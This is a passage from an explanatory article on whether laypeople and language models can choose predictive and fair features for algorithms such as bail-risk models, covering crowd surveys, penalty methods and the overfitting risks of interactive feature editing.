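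Trying every set soon becomes impossible, since each extra feature doubles the number of sets. Nine features give 512 sets and 30 give more than a billion. The researchers therefore used algorithms that Iyer and Bilmes developed in 2013 for submodular problems. The lecture slides *Understanding and Accounting for Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, by Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues, outline how the algorithm for the first problem works. It temporarily assigns each feature a fixed amount of unfairness, as though these amounts simply added up. That turns the search into a knapsack problem, which means packing the most valuable items into a bag without exceeding a weight limit. The algorithm then recalculates the amounts around the solution and repeats the process.

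The algorithms' mathematical guarantees hold only if accuracy, too, follows a regular pattern, rising with each added feature but by less each time. Real accuracy follows that pattern only roughly, and an extra feature can even make a model worse on new cases. The researchers therefore compared the algorithms' answers with an exhaustive search at 21 thresholds and found them close to the best possible. The algorithm always stayed within the unfairness limit when maximising accuracy. When minimising unfairness, it fell short of the required accuracy in 1 of 21 runs on the Broward data and 6 of 21 on a larger dataset with 30 features, but never by more than 0.6 of a percentage point.

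### Bail decisions and police stops

That larger dataset covers stops by New York police in 2011 under the city's stop-and-frisk programme, in which officers stopped and searched people on suspicion of a crime. The models had to predict whether the person was carrying an illegal weapon. A model could have been right 97% of the time by always predicting the more common outcome, so the researchers rebalanced the data so that guessing would be right only half the time.

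For each dataset, 200 American Mechanical Turk workers answered three yes-or-no questions about every feature. The question on disparity referred to one group being *falsely* predicted to be high risk more often than another, whereas the 2016 version referred only to one group being assessed as higher risk. Fewer than 5% of the workers gave contradictory answers, such as calling a feature unfair in general but fair if it increased disparity, and the researchers discarded those answers.

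The workers' views on police stops resembled their views on bail. They were most willing to accept features closely tied to the suspected crime, such as suspicion of violence, less willing to accept vaguer ones such as "acting furtively", and least willing to accept sex and race. However, many accepted one feature that concerns physical appearance, namely whether the person fitted a relevant description.

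The researchers trained a logistic regression on each of the 512 feature sets in the Broward data. For the police stops, they picked the 16 most informative features and trained all 65,536 possible models. In both datasets, the feature sets that people considered fairest produced less accurate models. Judging by the colour scales of the researchers' charts, accuracy ranged from about 54% to 68% on the Broward data and from about 50% to 75% on the police stops.

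On the Broward data, accuracy rose in steps as the unfairness limit increased. With a limit of zero, the model could use no features, because at least one worker objected to each one. Accuracy jumped when the limit was loose enough to allow prior offences, then rose slowly as the two charge-related features and the count of juvenile felonies were added. At a limit of 0.55, the optimal set changed to prior offences and age, and accuracy jumped again. Looser limits improved accuracy little further.

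The 2016 study, which used the same nine features, gives exact figures for three of its models:

| Model | Accuracy | Feature-apriori fairness |
|---|---|---|
| No features | 55.6% | 1.00 |
| Prior offences only | 63.0% | 0.95 |
| Most accurate of the 512 | 68.1% | 0.12 |

Prior offences alone provided about 60% of the improvement in accuracy that the features could make over having no information. The remaining improvement, five percentage points, would avoid about 50 wrong labels for every 1,000 defendants. Whether that justifies using age, sex and race is a moral question, and the method can only show how many wrong labels would result from each choice.

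The abrupt switch to age also shows how the method can depart from majority opinion. A limit below 0.5 is stricter than a majority vote on each feature, because more than half of the people must accept the entire set. If the limit is above 0.5, the set can include a feature that most people reject. The analyst chooses the limit, and that choice may matter more than anything in the survey, so a city that wanted laypeople to control the model would have to ask them about the limit too.

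The point at which age becomes admissible also depends heavily on the survey. The minimum unfairness of a model that uses age would be 0.645 with the 35.5% support that Nguyen and colleagues found, but about 0.13 with the 86.7% that van Berkel and colleagues found in 2019. Age could therefore be a minor concession or one of the last features that the same optimisation allows, depending on how the researchers asked the question.

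Grgić-Hlača and colleagues do not claim that Mechanical Turk workers are the right people to ask, and they note that judgements could come from any group, including experts. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) objects that relying on people's perceptions can bring hidden prejudice into the model. The score doesn't prevent this, because a prejudiced judgement of "fair" counts as much as any other. But prejudice did not lead the workers to accept race, which was among the least popular features in both datasets. People are more likely to accept a feature that sounds neutral but disadvantages one group.

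### Whether fair features lead to fair outcomes

The 2018 study also compared process fairness with the fairness of the models' errors, which it measured by adding up two gaps between white and non-white people:

*outcome unfairness = gap in false positive rates + gap in false negative rates*

The result is zero if each error rate is equal across the two groups, and it can be at most 2. For COMPAS itself, ProPublica's counts give a difference of 0.214 + 0.197, or about 0.41, between Black and white defendants.

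In both datasets, every model with high process fairness also had high outcome fairness. Among models with low process fairness, some treated the groups almost equally and others very unequally. The researchers concluded that, on these data, choosing features that people accept would also make outcomes fairer. If that held generally, a model chosen by the public would be unlikely to distribute its errors unfairly.

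There are good reasons to doubt that it does. A model with no features scores perfectly on both measures, since nobody can object to its features and it gives everyone the same label. A model with only one or two weak features may have small error gaps simply because it gives nearly everyone the same label too. In the 2016 survey, only prior offences and the two facts about the charge had more than 74% support. Any model that scores above 0.74 can use only those three features, which leaves 7 possible models besides the empty one. The pattern at the fair end of the Broward results therefore comes from a few closely related models. Still, the model that uses only prior offences is 7.5 percentage points more accurate than the empty one, and the 2016 study reports that its outcome fairness was very high.

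Small gaps in error rates do not guarantee high process fairness either. The most accurate model in the 2016 study used race and had a process fairness of only 0.12. Its two error-rate gaps came to just 0.23, so a designer who cared only about equal error rates would have had little reason to reject it.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues attribute their finding to the weak connection between race and the features people accepted in these two datasets, and they say that the link can fail where accepted features correlate with race. They measured the connection by mutual information, a statistic for how much knowing one fact tells you about another. Even when mutual information is low, a model can treat groups quite differently. Suppose a feature is present in 60% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size. Its mutual information with group membership is only about 0.03 on a scale from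 0 to 1, but a model that flagged everyone with the feature would flag the two groups at rates 20 percentage points apart.

Prior offences, the most popular feature, may be an example. In Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*, Julia Dressel, who studied COMPAS, says that Black Americans are more likely to have prior crimes on their record, and she considers this the most likely cause of the unequal error rates. She attributes part of the difference in records to police and courts being more likely to arrest and convict a Black person than a white person who commits the same crime. Her explanation of the error rates is hard to reconcile with the small gaps of the 2016 model that used only prior offences, unless the gaps depend strongly on the other features or on where the cutoff falls. Either way, 95% of people calling the feature fair is not evidence that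 it treats groups equally.

Wang and colleagues also ran a test on the Broward data, but their measure of a fair process does not involve the public. They paired similar people from different groups and compared explanations of the model's forecasts, which scored how much each feature contributed. The measure is close to 1 if the model appears to use the features in the same way for both groups. They then trained small neural networks with a penalty for differences between the explanations.

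Across seven datasets, the average score for similar reasoning rose from 0.16 to 0.92, while average accuracy fell by only 0.9 of a percentage point. The gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions narrowed on six of the datasets but widened slightly on the Broward data, from 0.239 to 0.261, even though the score there rose from 0.62 to 0.98. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to bias in the data. A model can apply the same reasoning to everyone and still flag one group more often, because the recorded facts about the two groups differ. A model whose features everyone accepts could produce the same disparity.

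### Penalties instead of votes

If fair features do not guarantee fair outcomes, a designer can build the outcomes into the choice of features. Belitz, Jiang and Bosch (2021), in *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, do this by giving unfairness a price. Their method considers the benefit of adding each new feature and looks for the highest value of:

*accuracy − weight × unfairness*

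They measure accuracy by AUC, which for the bail model would be the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Suppose that adding juvenile offences would raise the AUC by 0.02 and the gap in false positive rates by 0.01. If the gap has a weight of 1, the feature brings a net gain of 0.01 and is included, but if the weight is 4, it brings a net loss of 0.02 and is left out.

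Laypeople have no say in this method, despite the paper's title. It measures unfairness with one of six statistics calculated from the model's results, so it is procedural only in that it acts on the choice of features. Belitz and colleagues tried five weights for unfairness, from 0 to 4, on four datasets, one of them simulated, with three kinds of model. For most combinations, as the weight rose, the method picked sensitive features less often, and unfairness and accuracy fell roughly in proportion. Where unfairness was low to begin with, changing the weight affected neither unfairness nor accuracy.

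A comparison in *Fair Causal Feature Selection* (2023) suggests how much accuracy could be lost on the Broward data. A method labelled "Auto", apparently that of Belitz and colleagues, produced a model with 67.9% accuracy and a gap of 24 points between the groups' rates of positive predictions. A rival method, Seqsel, reduced the gap to 10 points, but its accuracy was 63.0%. The paper's own method, FairCFS, reached 57.2% accuracy, barely above the 55.6% that the 2016 researchers got with no features.

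In principle, an analyst could put lay objections into the same formula by using process unfairness as the penalty, but a penalty and a limit can lead to different choices. In the invented example above, a limit of 0.4 selects prior offences and the charge, but no penalty weight would select that pair. The charge adds one point of accuracy and 40 points of unfairness, so it is worth adding to prior offences only if the weight is below 0.025. At such a low weight, age is worth adding as well. *GESD* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of weighted sums, which can miss good compromises. The method it covers optimises for several goals at once, including similar explanations for different groups, and picks the final model by a rule that avoids doing very badly on any one goal.

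*A Multi-Component Reward Function with Policy Gradient for Automated Feature Selection* (Khadka and Paudel, 2025) describes a more recent method that also penalises proxies. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. Here, each action adds or removes a feature. The reward is the model's AUC, minus penalties for sensitive features and their proxies, plus a bonus for certain features that the designers want to keep. The penalty is 8 points for each sensitive feature, and other features are penalised more the more closely they are linked to a sensitive one. In the paper's example, a model uses age, education and income. Age adds 8 points to the penalty, education adds 2 because of its link with age, and income adds none, so the total is 10.

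AUC cannot exceed 1, so no improvement in accuracy can make up for a penalty of 8. The penalty is therefore close to a ban on the listed features, although it looks like a trade-off. The list, which includes age, gender and marital status, comes from American law on credit discrimination rather than from a survey of the public.

Khadka and Paudel tested the method on records of about 743,000 loans with 158 possible features. It chose eight of the features and predicted defaults better than an ordinary logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It also had the lowest bias score. But that score is calculated in the same way as the penalties the program was trained to avoid, and it is a sum over features, so smaller sets tend to score lower. The researchers did not compare errors between groups. The chosen features included a rating of the borrower's region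 and whether the borrower lives and works in different cities. Facts about place can be proxies for race, which was not among the sensitive features the researchers named.

*Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (2026) more directly measures each feature's influence on a model's bias. The disparity version of process fairness requires evidence on whether a feature widens the gap between groups, which such scores could provide. Votes could then determine whether people still accept the feature.

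Votes could also set the size of the penalties, with each feature's penalty equal to the share of people who object to it. But adding up those penalties would count some people more than once. In the five-person example, the penalty would be 0.4 for the charge and 0.6 for age. A model using both would have a total penalty of 1.0, as if all five people objected to it, when only four do because person 5 objects to both features.

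## Whether laypeople can pick out the features that predict

The search methods above use laypeople's judgments of fairness but measure accuracy from the data. Laypeople also have opinions about which features predict an outcome, and the quality of those opinions affects how much accuracy a model would lose under public control. People who can tell useful features from useless ones at least know what they are giving up when they exclude one.

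### Choosing and combining

People might be good at choosing features even if they are bad at making predictions. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) makes the best-known case for this view, arguing that people, and experts especially, are much better at selecting information than at combining it. In one study it cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They recorded several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did.

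Dawes also reports on models with random weights, whose builders fixed only the direction of each variable in advance. For instance, a higher test score always counted in an applicant's favour. Other models weighted every variable equally. The table shows the correlation between each set of predictions and the actual outcomes, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect match.

| Prediction | Judges | Judges' own predictions | Random weights | Equal weights |
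|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 29 clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' first-year grades | 80 graduate students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades | 41 graduate students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by teachers | A university admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

When a model used sensible variables and gave each weight the correct sign, even random weights predicted at least as well on average as the judges. However, the judges were specialists or psychology students rather than laypeople, and in most of these studies researchers had chosen the variables for them. The results show directly that people combine information badly, but Dawes only infers from the models' success that people choose it well.

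In another study, 43 loan officers chose the features themselves. They asked for five financial ratios to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and on average they classified 74% of the firms correctly. Using only the ratio of assets to liabilities would have classified 80% correctly, so the officers had apparently asked for more information than they could use well.

In one of Dawes's examples, a model predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. Only two of 30 happily married couples argued more often than they had sex, whereas all 12 unhappy couples did. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, points out that even a model this crude relies on some expertise in the choice of variables, since average rainfall in Nigeria would have been just as simple but useless. But most adults could have chosen the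 two variables in Dawes's example. Everyday knowledge would less obviously help them choose among thousands of possible predictors of an unfamiliar outcome.

### A vote on six life outcomes

In *Humans in the Loop*, Filippova, Gilroy and colleagues (2019) tested whether laypeople can pick out predictive features as part of the Fragile Families Challenge, a prediction competition. The data came from a study of children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000, about three-quarters of them to unmarried parents. Competitors used data from birth to age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and "grit" (perseverance), the family's material hardship and whether it faced eviction, and whether the child's main carer lost a job or took part in job training.

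The file contained 12,943 variables on 4,232 families, or about three variables per family. By Dawes's rule of thumb, an ordinary regression needs 15 or 20 people per variable before its weights are better than equal ones. Overfitting was therefore a severe risk, and good advice about which variables to use might have helped.

To get such advice, the researchers showed voters two possible predictors at a time, such as household income and the mother's education, and asked which would better predict a given outcome. Seven hundred Mechanical Turk workers cast 27,221 votes. A group of 104 experts, most of them invited because they had published research on the same data, cast 2,651 votes. Voters could also suggest new predictors, which expanded the list from 27 to 68. Each predictor's score was roughly the percentage of its pairings it won. Because the predictors were broad ideas, the researchers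 then matched them by hand to 271 variables in the data.

They used the votes in two ways. One was to keep the 271 variables and delete the other 98% of the file. The other was to keep everything but make it easier for the model to use variables that had done well in the vote. This relied on regularised regression, a method that guards against overfitting by charging the model for every weight that differs from zero. A variable gets a large weight only if it improves the fit enough to justify the charge. Filippova and colleagues gave the popular variables a discount, so that the computer looked for the weights with the lowest value of:

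*error on the training data + λ × the sum, over all variables, of (1 − score ÷ 100) × size of the variable's weight*

Here λ (lambda) sets the overall strength of the penalty, and "size" is a mixture of the weight's absolute value and its square. A variable that won 75% of its pairings has a factor of 0.25, so its penalty is a quarter of that for a variable with the same weight that nobody voted on. A variable with a score of 100 would have no penalty.

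The next table shows how much each use of the votes changed the mean squared error on held-out families, compared with a model that used all the variables but not the votes. The changes are calculated from the published results for one method of filling in missing answers. A minus sign means that the error fell.

| Outcome | All variables, expert scores | All variables, lay scores | Only the 271 variables, no scores |
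|---|---|---|---|
| School grades | −0.3% | −0.3% | +2.4% |
| Grit | +1.3% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Material hardship | +0.7% | +0.1% | +13.4% |
| Eviction | 0.0% | +0.1% | +0.7% |
| Carer's job loss | −1.1% | −0.8% | −0.6% |
| Carer's job training | +0.1% | +0.9% | +4.0% |

Deleting variables made the forecasts worse for five of the six outcomes, and much worse for material hardship. The scores made almost no difference. Averaged over the outcomes and the comparable versions of the model, the regression's error was lower than that of always guessing the average outcome by 5.39% without scores, 5.29% with expert scores and 5.25% with lay scores.

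Laypeople's scores were thus practically as good as experts' scores, but this is weak evidence of skill because neither improved the forecasts. The comparison is also weak for job loss and job training, since only four experts voted on each. The deletion results do not show which group chose better, because the 271 variables pooled the suggestions of both. However, the study's own staff did no better. They had constructed about 600 variables to summarise the data, and a model restricted to those was about as accurate as one restricted to the 271.

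The votes may not have helped because the regression had data on thousands of families and could already learn from it whatever the voters knew about income or schooling. The same advice might have helped more with only a few hundred families. There was also little room for improvement, since even the best version of the model reduced the error by only 7.67%. Some information may have been lost when the researchers translated ideas into variables. For example, "private school" became two survey items and "domestic violence" became several dozen. The voters also never saw how a choice affected the model's score, so they could not learn from their mistakes.

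### Thinking of features that nobody has recorded

The Fragile Families voters could only influence the use of facts that someone had already collected. In other research, laypeople suggest which facts to collect. For *Crowdsourcing Predictors of Behavioral Outcomes* (2012), Bongard, Hines and colleagues built websites where visitors answered questions that might predict their electricity use or their body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. Visitors could also pose new questions for others to answer.

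In under a week, 64 users of the BMI site came up with 56 questions. Several asked about known correlates of obesity, such as having obese parents or sitting down at work. The best predictor was whether people thought of themselves as overweight, which is accurate but explains little. The final model accounted for nearly 90% of the variation in BMI, but much of that is probably overfitting, since the model had almost as many questions as people and the researchers had no held-out data to test it on.

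A larger version of the electricity site provides better evidence. For *Crowdsourcing Predictors of Residential Electric Energy Usage* (2017), Wagy, Bongard and colleagues worked with the utility in Burlington, Vermont, and could match customers' answers to their electricity meter readings. The site had 627 participants, and its list grew to 632 questions, six of them written by experts. To check that the answers contained real information, the researchers trained a second model after shuffling the answers to each question among the customers. Its mean squared error was 1.031, compared with 0.883 for the model trained on the real answers.

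Customers wrote 38 of the 43 questions that the researchers list as most useful. Some were obvious, such as the number of televisions in the home. A less obvious one was whether people knew most of their neighbours by first name. But five of the experts' six questions made the list, compared with only about 6% of the customers'. This comparison favours the experts because their questions were on the site from the first day and had longer to collect answers.

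Swain, Berger and colleagues (2015), in *Participation and Contribution in Crowdsourced Surveys*, analysed earlier data from the Burlington site together with two other surveys, one on childhood predictors of adult BMI and one on bank balances. Between 10% and 22% of the questions correlated significantly with the outcome, compared with about 5% expected by chance. For example, adults whose families had regularly packed them a school lunch tended to have a lower BMI. The researchers were struck that practising yoga predicted bank balance, but it accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation. The questions most strongly correlated with bank balance included the size of the person's emergency fund, which is close to being the same quantity.

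The people who think of good questions may not be typical laypeople, either. At most 13% of the participants in any of these surveys posed a question, and one Burlington customer posed 318 of the 591 questions on the site at the time. Many participants in the savings survey came from a popular finance blog.

In *Democratizing AI*, Bagrow (2020) let online workers design the entire prediction task by writing one question whose answer would be predicted and four questions to predict it from. For annual income, the proposed inputs were whether the person had a job, the hourly wage, the hours worked per week and the weeks worked per year. These are excellent predictors because multiplying the last three gives the answer. The inputs proposed for predicting whether someone has a good doctor, which included the person's weight and blood pressure, are much less convincing. How well laypeople can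 find predictors evidently depends on how well they understand the outcome.

### Good suggestions, poor rankings

Unlike these surveys, *Flock* (Cheng and Bernstein, 2015) compared the crowd's features with the crowd's own forecasts, as Dawes did for experts. The crowd was made up of paid online workers. A worker sees two examples, such as a painting by Claude Monet and one by Alfred Sisley, guesses which is which and gives a reason. A computer groups similar reasons, and other workers turn each group into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the painting contains flowers. More workers answer the questions for every painting, and a learning algorithm sets how much each answer counts.

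The researchers tried this on six tasks where random guessing would be right half the time. In the table, "computer's features" are those that software can extract without human judgement, such as pairs of words in a text. Where the researchers tested two sets of these, the table gives the better result.

| Task | Workers' direct guesses | Model with workers' features | Model with computer's features | Model with both |
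|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet or Sisley | 64% | 74% | 69% | 77% |
| Honest or fake hotel review | 65% | 72% | 87% | 92% |
| Good or mediocre Wikipedia article | 78% | 78% | 77% | 84% |
| Popular or unpopular joke | 58% | 63% | 56% | 65% |
| Answer that the asker chose as best | 60% | 65% | 62% | 71% |
| True or false claim on video | 53% | 61% | not tested | not tested |

The model with the workers' features beat their direct guesses in five of the six tasks and tied in the other. Where the researchers also had computer-extracted features, adding the workers' features raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. The workers had no special expertise, but they fit Dawes's pattern. They noticed useful features of paintings and jokes but were worse than an algorithm at combining them into a prediction.

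They were also bad at judging which of their features mattered most. For each task, ten workers ranked ten of the features by importance, and Cheng and Bernstein compared the rankings with how strongly each feature correlated with the right answer. On a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical), agreement ranged from −0.18 to 0.16. Repetition was the strongest predictor of a joke's popularity, but the workers ranked it last on average.

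Some of this mismatch may come from noise in the ranking treated as true. With 200 examples, a correlation can be off by 0.07 in either direction, and the five best features for detecting lies had correlations between 0.09 and 0.14, too close together to rank reliably. But the workers did no better on tasks with clearer differences, such as judging Wikipedia articles, where the best feature had a correlation of 0.52.

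This makes the Fragile Families result less surprising. Voters had to say which of two plausible predictors was stronger, the kind of judgement Cheng and Bernstein's workers got wrong. If laypeople can recognise that a fact is relevant but can't say how relevant, a survey that asks for a ranking or a numerical score will mostly collect noise, though a list of suggested features could still be useful.

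### Why adding differs from deleting

A group of laypeople can be skilled enough to improve a model by proposing features, yet still damage it by removing them. Suppose that 10 of 100 possible features help to predict an outcome, and the group picks 7 of those 10 along with 20 useless ones. If the model previously had none of the 100, it gains 7 useful features. It also gains the 20 useless ones, but given enough data, the algorithm will give them weights close to zero. If the model previously had all 100 and the analyst keeps only the group's choices, it loses 3 useful features. Removing the other 70 useless ones helps little, because their weights were already close to zero.

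In the surveys by Swain and colleagues, roughly four out of five or more of the questions that participants proposed showed no significant link with the outcome. These proposals used up little more than the participants' time. Deleting features just as unreliably would do much more harm, because no algorithm can recover information that has been deleted from the data.

People who propose features can also be guided by the model's errors. *AdaFlock* (2018) describes a successor to Flock that shows workers cases the current model gets wrong and asks for features that would help classify them correctly. It found informative features in fewer rounds. People who delete features can't be guided in the same way, because removing a feature can't supply the missing fact that would explain an error.

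Removing features makes sense when data are scarce. A BMI model fitted to 64 people's answers to 57 questions would almost certainly have predicted better for new people if someone had removed most of the questions. Rough human judgement may then be better than none, although regularisation also reduces overfitting without anyone having to choose features.

In the kind of feature selection described in earlier sections, laypeople nearly always just remove features they consider unfair from a list that specialists have drawn up. They may have good reasons, but they should not expect this to make the model more accurate. A panel that could also suggest features might partly make up for the lost accuracy, for instance by proposing that a bail model include whether defendants have transport to court. The county would then have to collect that information, and other people might object to its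 use.

### When a few features are enough

The accuracy lost by deleting a feature also depends on whether the useful information is concentrated in a few features or spread over many. For bail, it seems to be concentrated in a few. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid trained simple models on the Broward data for their 2018 paper, *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*. A logistic regression with seven features was right about 67% of the time. One with only age and the number of previous convictions did equally well, and both slightly outperformed COMPAS, which was right about 65% of the time.

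If two features are enough, laypeople need to recognise only those two, and they seem able to. When van Berkel and colleagues showed them graphs of the risk, large majorities voted to keep both prior charges and age. Age had far less support when the 2016 survey asked whether using it was fair. This suggests that when a bail model loses accuracy under public control, the cause is more a moral objection to using age, a very informative feature, than ignorance about what predicts crime.

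Dressel and Farid also had Mechanical Turk workers read short descriptions of the defendants and predict who would reoffend. The workers' pooled answers were right 67% of the time, about as often as the algorithms. In a 2020 reply, *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but the algorithms beat people in three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants were not told after each case whether they had been right. Algorithms also did better than people when the descriptions included more risk factors.

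The reply mainly concerns people's skill at forecasting, and it fits Dawes's view that they struggle to combine many facts. But it is also a reason to be careful with the two-feature result. The public Broward file contains little besides criminal history and demographics, so a model restricted to age and previous convictions loses little of the information in the file. With richer records, deleting everything else could lose more. In the Fragile Families data, for example, the predictors of material hardship were evidently scattered across the file, and 271 variables chosen by hundreds of people could not replace the rest.

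### Choosing features by name

A layperson who votes on features usually sees only their names and a description of the decision. Large language models can also choose features from this information alone. In *LLM-Select*, Jeong (2024) asked models such as GPT-4 to rate features, for example how important blood pressure is for predicting heart failure, without showing them any patient data. The features they chose predicted about as well as those chosen by standard methods such as the LASSO, a regularised regression that drops variables by setting their weights to zero.

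Li, Tan and Liu (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Feature Selection*, found that language models made more effective and more robust selections when prompts described the features in words than when prompts supplied sample values to analyse. Knowledge about the world, without any data from the task, is evidently sometimes enough to pick out good features. The poor results of lay voting were therefore not inevitable just because voters saw only names.

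However, a language model's training data may have included text about the dataset on which researchers test it, so the model may reproduce a memorized answer. Researchers often check for this by replacing names such as "age" with labels such as "Feature 2". *From Prompts to Trees* (2026), a study of how language models classify data in tables, notes that this check is inconclusive because it also removes the meaning that the model would legitimately use. A drop in performance could come from losing either the memorized answer or that meaning. The study therefore also used two synthetic datasets from 2025, whose records could not have been in the models' training data.

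*When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* (2026) separates these influences more carefully by comparing selections of equal size across 18 datasets and hiding the identity of the dataset and the outcome when testing how much feature names help. Meaningful names substantially improved the choices of a small model, Qwen-7B, for predicting a quantity. The benefit was smaller for classifying cases and varied between datasets. Further training changed which features the model selected but did not make it consistently better than conventional statistical methods.

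These models are much weaker than the best available in late 2026, so newer ones may choose features better. The classification results are still relevant to lay voters, because bail and lending decisions usually involve sorting people into classes. If feature names contribute little to classification, a voter who must judge by names alone is at a disadvantage compared with an analyst who can test each feature on past cases.

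## What happens when people edit features and watch the score

In interactive machine learning, unlike in the Fragile Families vote, people see how their choices affect the model. When they add or remove a feature, a computer retrains the model within seconds and shows a new score. The most thorough experiment on whether this feedback helps found no improvement, even though people no longer have to guess how much each feature matters, which they have difficulty judging.

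### The editing loop

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, studied a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Its features are words and short phrases. Editing goes in rounds:

1. The screen shows a word, such as "best", with ten short extracts from reviews that contain it.
2. It also shows two scores, one for a model that uses the word and one for a model that doesn't.
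3. The person marks the word as relevant, which keeps it, or as irrelevant, which deletes it.
4. The computer retrains the model and shows the next word, whose scores depend on all the earlier deletions.

The score is F1, which combines the share of the model's "positive" labels that are correct with the share of truly positive reviews that the model finds. A perfect model scores 1. Other tools let people watch a measure of fairness instead.

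### Why the score can rise when the model doesn't improve

Suppose the score is the number of correct labels on 100 reviews, and deleting a certain word doesn't affect the model's accuracy in general. The deletion still changes four of the labels, and each change is as likely to correct a label as to spoil one. The score then rises by luck in 5 cases out of 16. A person who keeps the deletions that raise the score and undoes the rest gains 0.75 correct labels per attempt on average, or seven to eight over ten attempts. The model is no better than before on new reviews, because the edits have overfitted it to the 100 reviews used for the score.

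Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this effect with purely random data. They generated 20,000 cases with 10,000 random variables each and assigned each case one of two labels at random, so no model could be right more than 50% of the time on new cases. They used half the cases for training and held out the rest. A simulated analyst then kept only variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and built a model from the 500 strongest. The model was over 63% accurate on both halves. Its score on the held-out half was inflated because the analyst had already used those cases to choose the variables.

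The solution is to split the data three ways. The computer fits the model to a training set and calculates the visible score on a development set. Nobody looks at the test set until the editing is over. Edits that improve the model tend to raise its score on both the development and test sets, so if only the development score has risen, the edits have fit chance patterns in that set. Some interactive tools lack this safeguard, as Wu and colleagues point out. With one of them, Todd Kulesza and colleagues had seen scores generally improve as people gave more feedback.

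Tuning a model to raise its score often causes little overfitting. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 models and deliberately chose their settings, such as the learning rate, by their test scores. This inflated the scores on all five benchmarks, but the increase was often smaller than the variation from other sources of chance, and it barely changed which models ranked highest. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overfitting of this kind in about 60% of automated tuning runs. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites an analysis that found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website for prediction contests.

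Feature editing is riskier than the tuning that Fregonara and colleagues tested, because people have far more models to choose from and can react to the score at every step. The tuning compared 30 randomly drawn settings at a time. Someone who decides whether to keep each of 56 words is choosing among 72 quadrillion models.

### Crowd workers and invented scores

To study how people decide, Wu and colleagues first asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers to each judge whether 56 words would help a machine classify film reviews. The workers saw a score with and without each word. They believed the scores came from a real model, but the researchers had made them up to conflict often with common sense. The scores for "awful" fit common sense, at 97 with the word and 51 without it, but those for "amazing" did not, at 52 with the word and 94 without it.

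Both the score and the word's meaning influenced the workers, but on comparable scales, the strength of the emotion a word expresses had about three times as much influence as the difference in scores. A good score alone was usually not enough to make workers accept a neutral word. They took longer when the score and the meaning conflicted, so they evidently noticed the conflict. Afterwards, they rated the importance of their own knowledge of the words at 4.0 out of 5 and the importance of the score at 3.2.

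### Practitioners and a real model

For the second study, Wu and colleagues recruited 25 people from their university who had taken a machine learning course or built models. Each edited a real model, a random forest with about 6,460 words and phrases as features. The researchers used 400 reviews for training and 100 for development, and kept another 2,500 for the final test. The participants judged the 56 words most closely associated with positive or negative reviews and deleted 28 of them on average.

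| Average F1 | Before editing | After editing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development set, whose score participants saw | 0.767 | 0.807 | +0.040 |
| Test set, which they did not see | 0.774 | 0.763 | −0.011 |

On the test set, some participants' models improved and others got worse, although anyone watching the screen would have concluded that the editing had worked. The researchers could not find what distinguished the models that improved from those that got worse. Even among the models that improved, scores rose and fell during the editing.

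The researchers report that the average fall on the test set was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). This seems inconsistent with their other figures, because an average fall of 0.011 with a standard deviation of 0.019 across 25 people would normally be significant. Either way, the participants did not improve the test score on average.

Trying to raise the score was probably only part of the problem. Deletion would have raised the displayed score, on average, for 26 of the 56 words, and the participants deleted 14 of those. Someone who deleted 28 words at random would have removed about 13 of them. The participants, like the crowd workers, relied mainly on what the words meant, and they rated the score's importance at only 2.0 out of 5.

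Participants had some reason to distrust the score. Deletions that improved the score raised it by 0.043 on average, equivalent to about four of the 100 development reviews. A random forest also builds its decision trees partly at random, so its score can change even if the deleted word was irrelevant.

The performance result comes entirely from these practitioners, because no layperson in either study edited a real model. The crowd workers weighed meaning and score in almost the same proportions as the practitioners, so there is little reason to expect they would have done better. However, they varied more from person to person and said they cared more about the score, which could make them more prone to overfitting. The comparison of how much each group said they cared about the score is shaky, because the invented scores the crowd workers saw differed by up to 50 points, far more than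 anything the practitioners saw.

It is also uncertain how far the result applies to decisions about people. A panel editing a bail model with nine features can choose from only 512 models, and deleting a feature such as prior offences has a much larger real effect than deleting one word among thousands. The score would be a better guide for such a panel if there were enough held-out cases.

### Simulated editors

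To see whether the result depended on the setting, Wu and colleagues simulated 97,200 editing sessions. Some simulated editors followed only the score, some only the emotional strength of the words, and others a mixture based on the practitioners' decisions. They deleted features, replaced single words with longer phrases, or focused on fixing the model's errors on particular documents. Each editor continued until it had rejected 1,000 changes in a row.

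None of the three ways of deciding had a reliable effect on the test score, and neither did any of the three editing strategies. Other conditions made a difference:

| Condition | Average effect on test F1 |
|---|---|
| 500 documents for training and development | Gain |
| 1,000 documents | No reliable change |
| 5,000 documents | Loss |
| Film reviews | Slight gain |
| Tweets | Loss |
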